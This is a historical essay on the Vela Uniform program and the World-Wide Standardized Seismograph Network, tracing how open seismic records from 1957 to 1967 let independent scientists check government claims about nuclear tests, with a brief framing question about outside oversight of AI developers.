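# Vela Uniform and the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network: how open test-ban data produced independent checks on governments, and whether AI monitoring could do the same

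## Why a nuclear test ban needed better seismology, 1957 to 1959

Vela Uniform was a research program that the United States Department of Defense began in 1959 to find ways to detect underground nuclear explosions and tell them apart from earthquakes. The department's office for long-range research, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), ran and funded it as the seismic part of a wider effort called Project Vela. From 1961 the program equipped about 120 stations around the world with identical seismographs, forming the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN). Anyone could buy copies of the stations' records cheaply. The American government needed the network for diplomacy, to learn whether it could police a ban on nuclear tests. Because the records were open, scientists who took no part in the negotiations and needed nobody's permission to publish could also test what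 governments claimed about each other's explosions. A similar problem has now come up with artificial intelligence, where the companies that build the most capable systems also hold most of the evidence about them.

The pressure for a test ban came from fallout. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Bravo, with a yield of 15 megatons (the energy of 15 million tons of TNT), contaminated a Japanese fishing boat; one man died and several others fell seriously ill. By 1957 both superpowers were ready to discuss a ban, but they disagreed about whether monitoring had to come first. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996; CTBT stands for comprehensive test ban treaty), Moscow at first wanted all testing to stop before anyone set up a monitoring system, because inspectors on Soviet soil might be spies. Washington wanted the monitoring first, because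 a closed society might keep testing in secret and gain a lead in weapons.

The problem became harder on 19 September 1957, when the United States fired Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton (kt) device, inside the Nevada Test Site. It was the first underground nuclear explosion to keep all its radioactive products in the ground. Distant instruments can detect debris, pressure waves and radio signals from an explosion in the air, but only seismic waves from a deep underground test. A ban on all testing would therefore depend on seismology, a small science whose researchers had never done such work.

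### Waves, magnitudes and the four tasks

An earthquake or a buried explosion sends out several kinds of wave. P-waves (primary waves, which arrive first) are pulses of compression that travel through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. S-waves (secondary waves) also cross the interior, but more slowly, and they shake the rock at right angles to their direction of travel. Surface waves travel along the outside of the Earth. At a distant station, surface waves oscillate about once every twenty seconds, while P-waves and S-waves typically oscillate at 0.5 to 5 cycles per second. An instrument built to record one kind well may therefore record another badly.

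A seismograph records the motion of the ground as a trace called a seismogram, and seismologists calculate an event's magnitude from the height of that trace. The scale is logarithmic, so each whole step up means ten times the ground motion and about 32 times the energy, according to Michigan Tech's *How Do We Measure Earthquake Magnitude?*. Body-wave magnitude (mb) is measured from waves that pass through the Earth's interior, and surface-wave magnitude (Ms) from waves that travel along its surface. Estimating an explosion's yield in kilotons from either magnitude requires a conversion that depends on the rock, and the two superpowers would later dispute that conversion for years.

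Monitoring explosions involves four tasks. Detection means noticing a signal above the constant background trembling of the ground. Location means using the signal's arrival times at several stations to work out where it started. Identification means deciding whether the event was an earthquake or an explosion, and yield estimation means working out how large the explosion was. Politicians and journalists of the period often treated detection and identification as the same task, which caused a good deal of confusion.

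After the Rainier test, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons program, announced that instruments had picked up the shot no further than 250 miles (400 km) away. Scientists who knew this was wrong protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km, based on a seismogram from Alaska. The protest was an independent check of a sort, and it worked, but the new figure was not very solid either. Richards and Zavales point out that the Alaskan seismogram showed many wiggles about as large as Rainier's within 24 hours, and that roughly ten earthquakes a day worldwide make waves of that size. No one could have known from a single station's record that a bomb had gone off. Someone first had to match its wiggle with wiggles at other stations and show that they all came from one event.

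That kind of matching was difficult in the 1950s. Only a few dozen institutions in the world practised seismology, and their data were mostly paper records that outsiders rarely saw. The instruments covered a narrow range of frequencies, and one instrument could not record both strong and weak signals. Apart from Rainier, the records came entirely from earthquakes and small chemical explosions. US funding for pure seismology was about $0.7 million a year.

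There were plenty of seismographs, but too few were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. According to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), the Swedish delegate Alva Myrdal told a disarmament committee in 1962 that about 800 stations were in operation, and that about half of them had taken an active part in the International Geophysical Year of 1957, a worldwide program of coordinated observation. But a station's trace is of little use for measuring magnitude unless someone has calibrated the instrument by establishing how much ground movement a given movement on the paper represents. When American seismologists collected records of two larger Nevada tests in 1958, fewer than thirty of the stations that had recorded them were calibrated well enough.

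### The Geneva system

In early 1958 a committee under the physicist Hans Bethe advised the White House that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. Rainier was the only nuclear explosion the committee had as evidence. President Eisenhower then proposed that scientists from both sides meet to settle the technical questions. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who thought a ban was a political matter and not a scientific one, eventually agreed. The Soviets saw the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans meant it to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

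The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada on one side and scientists from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania on the other. They agreed without much trouble on how to detect tests in the atmosphere and the oceans. Underground tests were harder, and there the discussion again depended on data from Rainier. In *The Need for Detection*, Bacher (1962), who had been one of the American delegates, recalled that Western knowledge of underground explosions was "very fragmentary". He added that Rainier's records differed a good deal from station to station, and that scientists knew only roughly what size of earthquake the test corresponded to.

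The experts had one accepted method for telling explosions from earthquakes, which was to look at the direction of first motion. An explosion pushes the rock outward on every side, so the first P-wave to reach any station should be a compression that moves the ground up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing the rock in some directions and pulling it in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. A clear downward first motion at even one station therefore shows that the event was an earthquake. Upward motion at every station is consistent with an explosion but doesn't prove one, because there may have been no station in the places where an earthquake would have moved the ground down.

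It also needed many stations. The first movement of a P-wave is often small, and a seismologist has to see it clearly above the noise to read its direction. The conference accepted a Western rule that at least five suitably placed stations should get a strong signal. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for American intelligence officers soon after the conference, explains that this rule largely determined the size of the network. The Western scientists calculated that identifying 1 kt explosions anywhere in the world would take about 650 stations. The Soviets offered about 100, which would never provide five clear first motions from so small an event.

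As a compromise, the Western side suggested a less ambitious network that could distinguish explosions from earthquakes well at 5 kt and above. This required 160 to 170 land posts by Western criteria and 130 by Soviet criteria. The Soviets accepted the Western figure shortly before the talks ended. The scheme followed a proposal by William Penney, the head of the British delegation. Each post would have an array of about ten seismometers and, according to Scoville, about 30 specialists plus support staff. Posts would be about 1,000 km apart in earthquake-prone areas and further apart elsewhere, with 15 to 20 in the Soviet Union. About ten ships would fill gaps at sea, though not for seismic monitoring.

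The experts expected this system to identify at least 90 percent of seismic events equivalent to 5 kt. *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes their estimate that the rest would include 20 to 100 earthquakes a year in continental areas that could not be told apart from deep explosions of about 5 kt. The lower figure was the Soviet estimate and the higher one was American. Inspectors would have to visit the sites, look for fresh tunnels and other signs of activity, and, as a last resort, drill for radioactive material. The conference did not settle how many visits there would be or who could veto them.

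The Soviets had also argued for a much cheaper arrangement, in which existing earthquake stations would do most of the seismic work. The Western delegates refused because, they said, a technician at most stations could reverse the recorded direction of first motion by switching a few wires. A compression would then appear on the paper as its opposite, and a bomb would look like an earthquake. Because identification depended on this one feature of the trace, stations inside the Soviet Union with only Soviet crews were of little use to the West as evidence, however good their instruments. One remedy was to put foreign staff at every post, which is why the network was so expensive and, to Moscow, so intrusive. Another would have been to rely on stations beyond the tester's reach, but in 1958 few people thought distant records could be good enough.

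Scoville came away believing that the Soviets did not then intend to cheat. They had pressed for a system sensitive enough to detect explosions down to 1 kt, and a government planning secret tests would have welcomed the higher threshold that the West suggested. But Edward Teller, the physicist who led the opposition to a ban, complained that the conference had hardly considered deliberate evasion. The experts had reported that an effective control system was technically feasible, and on 31 October 1958 diplomats began negotiating a treaty on that basis.

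### How new data undid the agreement

In October 1958 the United States carried out Hardtack II, a series of nuclear tests in Nevada. Published counts of its underground explosions differ slightly. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, counts seven, five of which produced significant seismic waves. Richards and Zavales count eight, of which only two, Logan (5 kt) and Blanca (19 kt), were good enough for judging the Geneva system. Seismologists calibrate their methods against ground truth, meaning independently known facts about an event, such as its place, time, depth and yield. Before that October, their ground truth for contained nuclear explosions came from a single test, Rainier, so by either count Hardtack II greatly enlarged the sample.

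American officials discussed the unwelcome results on 30 December, using a summary that is included in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The largest seismic signals were only about 60 percent as strong as expected from the Rainier test. Beyond 2,000 km, the first motion was also weaker relative to the rest of the signal. A working group of seismologists concluded that the Geneva experts' statements about 5 kt explosions applied more nearly to explosions of about 20 kt. James Fisk, who had led the American delegation in Geneva, told the meeting that the ability to detect explosions had hardly changed and that the main loss was in the ability to identify them. He added that the uncertainty remained large and that further tests might raise or lower the figures.

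A somewhat weaker signal does so much harm because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. If a 5 kt explosion has a lower magnitude than people thought, it could be hidden among many more earthquakes of the same magnitude. The seismologists lowered Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06 because the seven best stations near it had given what now looked like abnormally large readings. They also found first motions harder to read than they had assumed, and now wanted the first motion to be three times the noise level, where twice had seemed enough.

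James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, gave the news to his Soviet counterpart on 5 January 1959. A few weeks later Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, presented figures to Congress. The Geneva experts had expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year to be indistinguishable from 5 kt explosions. Romney now estimated 700 to 3,000, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. The American government believed this at the time, but by the early 1970s seismologists had found that the true number for those two countries was approximately zero. The estimate depended on how many earthquakes of each size occur in a year, how small an event the network could handle, and what magnitude a given yield produces. None of these was firmly established in 1959. Few people outside government could offer better answers, because the records that might have supplied them were scattered, uncalibrated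 or missing.

The second setback was a theory from Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the Air Force. He argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which might weaken the signal by a factor of as much as 300. Experts advising the White House thought a factor of about ten more likely, and Press pointed out in *Scientific Aspects of the Nuclear Test Ban* in 1960 that the digging would be slow, costly and difficult to hide from intelligence agents. But even with a factor of ten, a fairly large test might look like a small one. Soviet scientists disputed the physics and were outraged that the Americans were spending their time on ways to evade the treaty. Opinions on the physics did not follow opinions on a ban, however. Latter, who opposed a ban, presented the theory together with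 Bethe, who wanted one.

Soviet and American experts argued over all of this at Technical Working Group 2 in Geneva in November and December 1959. Much of the argument was about which readings to count. For Blanca, the American scientists averaged every station and got a magnitude of 4.8. The Soviets got 5.1 by leaving out two Californian stations with unusually low readings and the stations between roughly 1,100 and 2,500 km away, where the structure of the Earth's upper mantle weakens the waves. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, that gap means a factor of two in ground motion. The gap widened when each side estimated how many earthquakes a year would be larger than a 1 kt explosion. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000. The Americans now estimated 25,000, while the Soviets estimated 7,400 at first and 3,000 in their final report.

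The Soviets also refused to accept the Hardtack II data as relevant, because the instruments, designed by Hugo Benioff of Caltech, were not exactly those the conference had specified. The Americans replied that no existing instrument, including any Soviet one, met the specification. The objection was partly a quibble, but nobody could have made it if the stations had all carried one agreed instrument, and the two sides would have disagreed less over averages if more of the stations had been calibrated. Barth, who read the verbatim records, found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. He found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and he judged the Americans' worries genuine. With so few data, honest people could reach either result. No group of scientists outside the two delegations had enough records of its own to say which result was better.

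### The Berkner panel

By the time of that meeting, the White House had received advice on what to do. At the discussion on 30 December 1958, James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, had promised to set up a committee, and the officials present had approved its terms of reference. The committee was to find out whether existing technology could improve the Geneva system without adding manned control posts, and to recommend a research program.

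The committee's formal name was the Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959), but people generally called it the Berkner panel after its chairman, Lloyd Berkner. It met in Washington on 6 and 7 January 1959. Twelve people signed its first report: Berkner, Benioff, Bethe, Romney, the Caltech seismologist Frank Press, the Princeton mathematician John Tukey, John Gerrard, David Griggs, Jack Hamilton, Julius Molnar, Jack Oliver and Kenneth Street. A White House summary in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents lists a chairman and 13 other experts, so the panel may have grown or some members may not have signed.

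As described above, the Geneva system was weak because it relied mainly on a single phenomenon, the direction of the first P-wave. The panel started from this weakness, considered 13 possible improvements and picked out four.

The first was to use surface waves. Early work at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory suggested that earthquakes and explosions produce different proportions of the two main types of surface wave. The panel estimated that surface waves could identify a quarter of the earthquakes equivalent to 5 kt or more, and thought this estimate was conservative. It admitted that the evidence came from instruments not designed for the purpose.

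Another proposal was to place unmanned stations 170 km apart between the manned posts in earthquake regions. A 1 kt explosion would then give a readable first motion at nine stations on average. The plan would have required about 35 unmanned stations for each manned post, at $10,000 to $30,000 apiece for the apparatus alone, not including access roads. The panel warned that the stations would be difficult to maintain and might be tampered with.

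The two remaining ideas were meant to reduce the effect of background noise. Using arrays of 100 seismometers instead of ten would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a further factor of 1.5 to 2.5. Placing instruments at the bottom of holes several thousand feet deep might improve the detection of small signals about tenfold, if engineers could make them work there.

The panel based its estimates on Rainier and Hardtack II, and wrote that these estimates shared "all the limitations of that small sample". It therefore concluded more broadly that governments had supported seismology less strongly than many other sciences, and that vigorous research was certain to bring improvements nobody could yet predict. Several signatories were recommending money for their own field, which is a reason to discount this conclusion a little. But Bethe and Tukey were not seismologists, and the dispute in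 Geneva later that year supported the panel's view.

The recommendation with the longest-lasting consequences took up only two sentences of the panel's January report. The Conference of Experts had already suggested supplying new instruments to the world's existing seismic stations, and the panel wanted this done within a year, "even if it must be done unilaterally by the U.S." In its March reports, the panel recommended that 100 to 200 existing stations receive modern instruments as soon as possible.

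These were the same sort of ordinary earthquake stations that the Western delegates had refused to accept in 1958 as a way to police a test ban. A station in Bolivia or Sweden could still be useful despite being outside the Soviet Union, because much of what the experts lacked was knowledge of earthquakes: how many occur at each magnitude, how their waves weaken with distance, and how their seismograms differ from those of explosions. Earthquakes supply such data every day, and hardly anyone has a motive to falsify them. By late 1960 Press was calling the plan the "giveaway" program and comparing it to giving one hundred 100-inch telescopes to observatories around the world. He thought that a researcher in some remote country might use the new equipment to improve detection significantly. He also said that geophysics would at least have gained if the negotiations collapsed.

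The panel proposed about $18 million a year for this and other improvements in seismology, about 25 times what the field had been receiving. It wanted another $12 million in each of two years for underground chemical and special nuclear explosions, which would add to the sparse ground truth from Rainier and Hardtack II. On 25 June 1959, according to a note in the ICAAD archive, Senator Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote to Killian to ask what the administration was doing to carry out the recommendations, and asked to be told as soon as possible if it needed more money.

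## Who ran Vela Uniform, who was paid and what stayed secret, 1959 to 1971

Officials had already decided which department would do the work by the time Senator Anderson wrote. On 23 April 1959 Killian met John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, and they assigned the research recommended by the Berkner panel to the Defense Department, with help from the commission and NASA. The commission could not lead the research because some of its senior figures bitterly opposed any restriction on testing.

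On 2 September 1959, the secretary of defense gave the program to ARPA, which was nineteen months old and knew little about seismology. The obvious candidate had been an Air Force office that already watched for foreign nuclear tests. It had more expertise in the subject than anyone else in government, and it had drafted the first research proposals expecting to manage the program. ARPA issued its first work order in October and received a formal directive on 30 December. The first public announcement came on 7 May 1960.

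Vela Uniform dealt with underground explosions. Two other branches of Project Vela looked for explosions at high altitude and in space, Vela Sierra with instruments on the ground and Vela Hotel with satellites. ARPA's original assignment was mostly about underground tests. The agency was to equip the worldwide network of stations, pay for research on detection, test stations of the kind the Geneva experts had proposed, and set off nuclear and chemical explosions. It was also to set up a seismic data center, do technical work for the Geneva negotiators when they needed it, and study how inspectors might examine a suspicious site. *Vela Uniform, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a 1961 article in the journal *Geophysics*, described the policy behind this work, which was that the United States would sign a test ban only if an effective control system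 could police it.

ARPA had a headquarters staff of about seventy, so it could not do the work itself. It sent orders to other agencies, which hired and supervised the contractors. Vela Uniform had about forty major contracts and several government partners, including the Air Force, the Geological Survey, the Coast and Geodetic Survey and the Defense Atomic Support Agency. When General Austin Betts became ARPA's director at the end of 1959, he found a six-month backlog of orders across the agency's programs. He recalled that the partner agencies did their own work first and that ARPA's orders "used to sit months on somebody's desk".

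It was also awkward, because ARPA's main partner in almost every part of Vela Uniform was the Air Force office that had hoped to run it. That office had the experts, the data and some money of its own, and it resented having to serve a newcomer. Jack Ruina, ARPA's director from 1961 to 1963, believed the Pentagon had been right to choose ARPA but admitted, "Nobody in our place knew as much." The Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations seem to have wanted advice on detection that was independent of the intelligence agencies. ARPA was formally separate from those agencies but depended on one of them, the Air Force office, for technical help.

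### Where the money went

Project Vela as a whole began with about $8 million from the Defense Department's emergency funds in fiscal year 1960, and ARPA later added about $40 million for it to its 1961 request. The National Academies' *Major Federal Earthquake Programs* puts federal spending on seismology research alone at about $500,000 in 1957 and almost $30 million by 1961, much of it for installing the WWSSN. The Berkner panel had asked for about $30 million a year in the most expensive years of its plan, including the test explosions.

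ARPA's seismic work cost $20 million to $30 million a year for much of the 1960s and about $10 million by 1972. In 1971 Senator Clifford Case of New Jersey complained that ARPA's spending on Vela had fallen from more than $40 million in 1963 to $12.8 million. The agency's defenders replied that the early budgets had paid for expensive equipment, including satellites, and that analysis was cheaper. This explains some of the fall, but by then ARPA was also planning to end the seismic research.

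Civilian agencies spent much less. According to the National Academies, total federal support for earthquake research in 1967 was $7.4 million, about half of it for engineering. This figure almost certainly excludes ARPA's detection work, so the Pentagon was probably still the largest funder of seismology several years after its spending had peaked.

The most expensive idea was the Large Aperture Seismic Array, some 500 seismometers spread over a large area of Montana. Computers would combine their signals so that the random noise at each instrument partly cancelled out and faint events stood out more clearly. Robert Frosch, who ran the Vela office, argued that even $200 million would be a small price for a breakthrough in arms control. President Johnson dedicated the array in October 1965. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara made a preliminary decision to pay for a world system of ten to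 twelve such stations before anyone had analyzed much of the array's data.

The most damaging criticism came from seismologists who worked with the Air Force's own detection system. They had an interest in the outcome, since a world network of arrays would have competed with that system, but their technical case was sound. McNamara reversed his decision, and in the autumn of 1966 reviewers from outside ARPA found that the array reduced noise less than its designers had hoped. They concluded that a network of smaller stations would do as well or better for much less money. The array still helped seismologists by bringing modern data processing into their field on a large scale.

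The historian Kai-Henrik Barth argues that military money and the government's need to police a test ban turned seismology from a small academic science into a large enterprise that joined universities, the military and industry. In *Charles Archambeau* (1998), Barth interviewed Archambeau, a seismologist who trained at Caltech and worked on detecting underground explosions. Archambeau described what Vela Uniform had done for his career and for the field. He also campaigned for a test ban treaty, so Pentagon support did not lead all seismologists to the same political view.

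Former directors of ARPA made even larger claims. Robert Sproull, who succeeded Ruina, remembered most of the equipment used before the program as "Dark Ages instruments, almost 18th Century", and Charles Herzfeld, who followed Sproull, thought Vela had completely changed geology. Both were praising their own agency, but other sources confirm that the field's instruments were poor in the 1950s. The field could also hardly have stayed the same after its federal support grew roughly sixtyfold in four years.

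ARPA's clearest influence on the research it paid for was on the choice of subjects. By the late 1960s it was putting heavy emphasis on how a country might evade a ban, for instance by testing in a cavity, hiding a test's signal in that of an earthquake, or firing several explosions to imitate an earthquake. It gave much less publicity to the obstacles to these methods. ARPA's experts pointed out, for example, that a 20 kt explosion in dry alluvium, a loose sediment, might look like a 1 or 2 kt explosion in hard rock. They seldom added that Soviet deposits of alluvium were probably too shallow for this, so the test would leave a crater visible to satellites. Even if each finding was correct, the selection made a ban look harder to police than it was.

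ARPA tried to extend its seismic program to the study of earthquakes for their own sake, but Congress decided the subject was not military enough, and the agency dropped it in the early 1970s.

### Seven explosions with known answers

Vela Uniform also paid for underground nuclear tests. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare and Vela Uniform Program Sites* (2022) lists seven between October 1963 and July 1971. For each test, seismologists compared records from several places.

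| Test | Date | Place | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoal | 26 October 1963 | Sand Springs Range, Nevada | 12 kt |
| Salmon | 22 October 1964 | Tatum salt dome, Mississippi | 5.3 kt |
| Long Shot | 29 October 1965 | Amchitka Island, Alaska | 80 kt |
| Sterling | 3 December 1966 | Cavity left by Salmon | 0.38 kt |
| Scroll | 23 April 1968 | Nevada Test Site | under 20 kt |
| Diamond Dust | 12 May 1970 | Nevada Test Site | under 20 kt |
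| Diamond Mine | 1 July 1971 | Nevada Test Site | under 20 kt |

The United States was already exploding many weapons underground in Nevada, but ARPA also wanted explosions in other settings, partly because of differences in rock. The strength of the seismic signal depends heavily on whether the explosion is in granite, salt or tuff (a soft rock made of volcanic ash), so a formula based only on the usual Nevada sites could badly misjudge a test somewhere else.

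Vela Uniform also sought ground truth, meaning seismic events whose location, time and size were already known. Seismologists locate an earthquake by assuming how fast waves travel through the Earth. If the assumptions are wrong, the location will be wrong too, and there is no independent way to check it from the earthquake alone. With an explosion, the engineers know where they put the device and when they fired it. A seismologist can calculate the position from distant seismograms and compare it with the real one to measure the method's error. If the yield is known, seismologists can also learn what magnitude an explosion of that size produces in that rock.

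Shoal added a comparison with earthquakes. The planners chose its site, in granite about 30 miles from the town of Fallon, because the region had frequent natural earthquakes. When an earthquake and an explosion start in nearly the same place, their waves follow nearly the same path to a distant station, so the rocks along the way affect both similarly. Any remaining difference between the two seismograms is then more likely to come from the events themselves.

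The device went off 1,211 feet (369 m) underground. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *LM Marks Closure of the Shoal Site* (2020), dozens of reporters, scientists and officials watched from an overlook. Few nuclear tests of the period had an invited audience like this, and the publicity suited a program meant to show that the government took verification seriously.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground testing legal, largely because the parties could not agree on how to verify a ban. The department also describes Shoal as preparation for catching underground tests that broke this treaty, which is misleading, because the research at Shoal mattered for a wider treaty that did not yet exist.

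Salmon was the first half of Dribble, ARPA's project to test Latter's cavity theory. ARPA needed rock in which a large hole would stay open, so it used a salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi. Salmon's 5.3 kt device was packed tightly into the salt. Its explosion gave seismologists the signal of an unmuffled blast in salt and hollowed out a cavity. Two years later the experimenters fired Sterling, a 0.38 kt device, inside that cavity.

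The cavity muffles the explosion by spreading its force over a wide surface. A bomb packed into rock crushes the rock around it and drives a strong pulse outward. In a big enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is much lower, so the rock springs back instead of breaking and less of the energy leaves as seismic waves. Because Salmon and Sterling shared a site, seismologists could compare their signals at the same stations without correcting for different rocks or paths, though they had to allow for Salmon being fourteen times larger. They found that the cavity had weakened the signal by a factor of about 70, well below Latter's 300 but far above the 10 the White House's advisers had expected.

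The experiment showed that the theory was right in principle, which was bad news for test-ban supporters, but also that the method would be difficult in practice. The Americans had made their cavity with a much larger explosion, which distant stations could record. A government that wanted to cheat would have had to do the same or dig the cavity out by hand, with the cost and visible activity that Press had pointed to in 1960.

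Chemical explosions were a cheaper source of known signals. In the mid-1960s the program used obsolete Navy munitions in a project called CHASE, short for "cut holes and sink 'em". Crews loaded the munitions onto ships, sank the ships off the American coast and blew up the munitions under water. Seismologists recorded how the waves weakened as they crossed the United States.

### An open program beside a secret network

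ARPA's university contractors worked largely on unclassified problems, published in ordinary journals and met at open conferences. The WWSSN's records were also open. The Air Force office ran a separate network, the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System, whose records and capabilities were secret. Pellerin (2011), in *Defense Nuclear Monitoring System Helps in Disasters*, traces this network back to 1947. The office is now called the Air Force Technical Applications Center, and it keeps a low profile even among intelligence agencies, according to the Arms Control Wonk blog post *AFTAC*.

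One of the Air Force center's seismic stations, at Alice Springs in central Australia, is officially named the Joint Geological and Geophysical Research Station, and officials presented it as a source of useful information about Australian geology. The Nautilus Institute's *Joint Geological and Geophysical Research Station* found that Australia's geological agency had no apparent role there. In 2016 a small American detachment ran the station, and its data went straight to the center's headquarters. A WWSSN station at a university a few hundred miles away might record the same earthquake, but its host could read the seismogram and anyone else could order a copy.

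Secrecy caused trouble inside the government too. ARPA's staff needed some of the Air Force's classified data to decide which research was worth paying for and avoid repeating work, and Ruina spent much of his time as director trying to get access to it. The Air Force side thought it absurd for a group with so little experience to be in charge of the subject and to insist on working in public. The quarrel eased only after a complete test ban stopped being a national priority and ARPA turned to improving the military's own monitoring.

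The best evidence of why officials wanted the program to be open comes from a meeting on 7 April 1960. George Kistiakowsky, who had replaced Killian as science adviser, told Betts, Press, Tukey and officials from several agencies that Eisenhower personally gave the program high priority and wanted it to improve detection rather than just define its limits. The State Department stressed that the president supported an open, cooperative program whose results the Soviets could see. An open program would let the US government show how hard it was working on the problem.

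This account fits the Pentagon's choice of ARPA over the Air Force, made partly because the program would need considerable public exposure during the negotiations. But it rests on what Betts remembered in 1975, fifteen years after the meeting, and it concerns Vela in general, while the reasons for opening the WWSSN's records are poorly documented. ARPA's files have large gaps before 1967, and the directors who later spoke about the network praised its results more than they explained its rules.

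ARPA may also have kept the data open so that foreign institutions would host the instruments and look after them. It had planned the WWSSN mainly as a research network, with some general benefit to detection, although *Vela*, a short history on DARPA's website, presents it as a means of detecting underground tests. The instruments would go into universities and observatories in about forty countries, many of which would have been reluctant to host a secret American listening post. A host that could keep and use the data also had a reason to maintain the equipment. This motive is an inference from the network's design, and no one seems to have written it down at the time. Looking back in 1975, a later director of the program said that installing uniform instruments and sending repairmen round every six months had seemed "the dullest thing you can imagine", and was amazed for that reason at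 the daring of the plan.

ARPA was more cautious about releasing conclusions than about releasing records. In July 1970 it held an unclassified conference at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, on distinguishing explosions from earthquakes. The program manager who prepared the proceedings for publication, a respected seismologist who favored a test ban, added a short, optimistic summary, which went out without the usual full approval. On 11 April 1971 the *Washington Post* based a story on it, headlined "Tiniest A-Blasts Identifiable Now". The headline went well beyond the summary, which contained qualifications and did not say that every test was detectable. ARPA then tried to withdraw the proceedings and replaced the summary with a more cautious one.

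Senator Case accused the agency of suppressing scientific data. Three seismologists from the University of California at San Diego, who had seen both versions of the summary, wrote that the first better represented their views. They were a small minority of those at the conference, and ARPA was entitled to replace one employee's summary with another. But the three had attended and knew the research, so they could publicly dispute the Pentagon's account without its permission. The dispute led to congressional hearings that October, at which Stephen Lukasik, by then ARPA's director, and Carl Romney of the Air Force gave probably the fullest unclassified review of American seismic detection since the 1963 treaty.

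Ruina, who thought well of that testimony, was less satisfied with ARPA's overall record. "We didn't insist on opening up the data to enough people," he said in 1975, and added that the agency had never pushed for an underground test ban harder than its Air Force partner would allow. One of the Woods Hole scientists who testified in 1971 was almost certain that the secret national system, combined with the open data, could detect more than the open data alone, but without access to classified information he could not say how much more.

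## How the network made and shared its records, 1960 to 1967

ARPA assigned the building of the WWSSN to the Coast and Geodetic Survey, a Commerce Department agency that had run seismic observatories for years. The plan was well advanced by the autumn of 1960, and ARPA's *Project VELA Proceedings of Symposium, October 1960* already covers the network's layout and operation. The survey published performance specifications and asked for bids in November, and awarded the contract early in 1961.

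A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, guided the design. According to the National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, the committee wanted reliable, proven instruments that needed no extensive further development. The network had a small precedent in the long-period seismographs that the Lamont observatory installed in widely separated places in 1956 and 1957 for the International Geophysical Year. The National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation* says the WWSSN later used experience gained from those stations. The cautious design allowed the survey to open stations within a year of publishing the specifications. It also committed the network to photographic paper, so later researchers who wanted digital data had to convert the records by hand.

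Albuquerque, New Mexico, usually counts as the first station, starting in October 1961. Glover's *Catalog of Seismogram Archives*, a government list from 1983, dates Albuquerque to 3 October but three other American stations to September: Florissant in Missouri, Ogdensburg in New Jersey, and Dallas. Albuquerque was the survey's own laboratory, so it may have been the first installation that the survey regarded as complete.

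The Soviet Union carried out its first underground nuclear test on 11 October 1961, in East Kazakhstan, with a magnitude of about 4.8. Richards and Zavales report that six stations of the new network detected it, as did one in Sweden. Glover's list shows only about half a dozen stations open by then, so if both counts are right, nearly every working station in the network detected it. Analysts apparently recognized it as an underground nuclear test, but until the 1980s a larger explosion in February 1962, which the Atomic Energy Commission announced the same day, was thought to be the first Soviet underground test. Anyone could get the October seismograms on film, but a researcher had to know to look up that date.

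The network had 90 stations by the end of 1963, 117 by the end of 1967, and reached 121 in all. Published totals run from 115 to about 125, partly because some stations closed while others were still opening. In *A decade of international cooperation brings a standard seismic point of view* (1971), the US Geological Survey, which later took over the network, counted 115 stations in 61 countries and territories.

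### What the hosts did and where the stations stood

The survey installed and maintained the equipment and copied the records. The host institution provided a site and the people who ran the station every day. According to the National Academies, survey technicians visited once a year to make repairs and check the calibration, though a later Vela director remembered visits every six months.

By 1967 Vela Uniform had spent about $9 million on equipment, installation, maintenance and repair. American institutions had contributed more than $2.7 million, and foreign scientific organizations perhaps more than $6.5 million. ARPA paid for about half of the network, at roughly $75,000 a station. Running the network cost less than $1 million a year. ARPA's entire contribution to the WWSSN was less than half of what it spent on seismic research in a typical year of the period.

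The survey mostly chose institutions that had shown a continuing interest in seismology, or that seemed likely to start a research program if they had good instruments. It picked a few other places because they were quiet or filled a gap on the map. USGS mentions sites at a castle in Italy, a police station in Iceland and an abandoned gold mine in Australia, and Glover's list includes a cave near Trieste and the South Pole.

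By 1967 stations stood around much of the Soviet border, at Kirkenes in Norway, Nurmijärvi in Finland, Istanbul in Turkey, Tabriz and Mashhad in Iran, Quetta and Lahore in Pakistan, Seoul in South Korea, and Matsushiro in Japan. Lahore and Mashhad, the nearest of these to the test site in East Kazakhstan, were each about 2,000 km away. The distance helped most of the network record Soviet tests, because those stations lay beyond the range at which the upper mantle weakens P-waves, where the waves are strong again. This became the normal distance for monitoring Soviet tests.

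The map had large blanks for political reasons. The Soviet Union and its allies did not take part. Neither did China and France, which were developing nuclear weapons and wanted to keep the option of testing them. French-speaking countries elsewhere also stayed out. Many had been French colonies until about 1960 and may have followed France's lead, though some could have had their own reasons.

Glover's list contains two exceptions to this usual account. It includes Lormes, in central France, with an opening date of March 1966, and Coppermine, in the Canadian Arctic. The same catalog lists Coppermine as part of Canada's national network, so the station may have belonged to both networks or merely appear twice.

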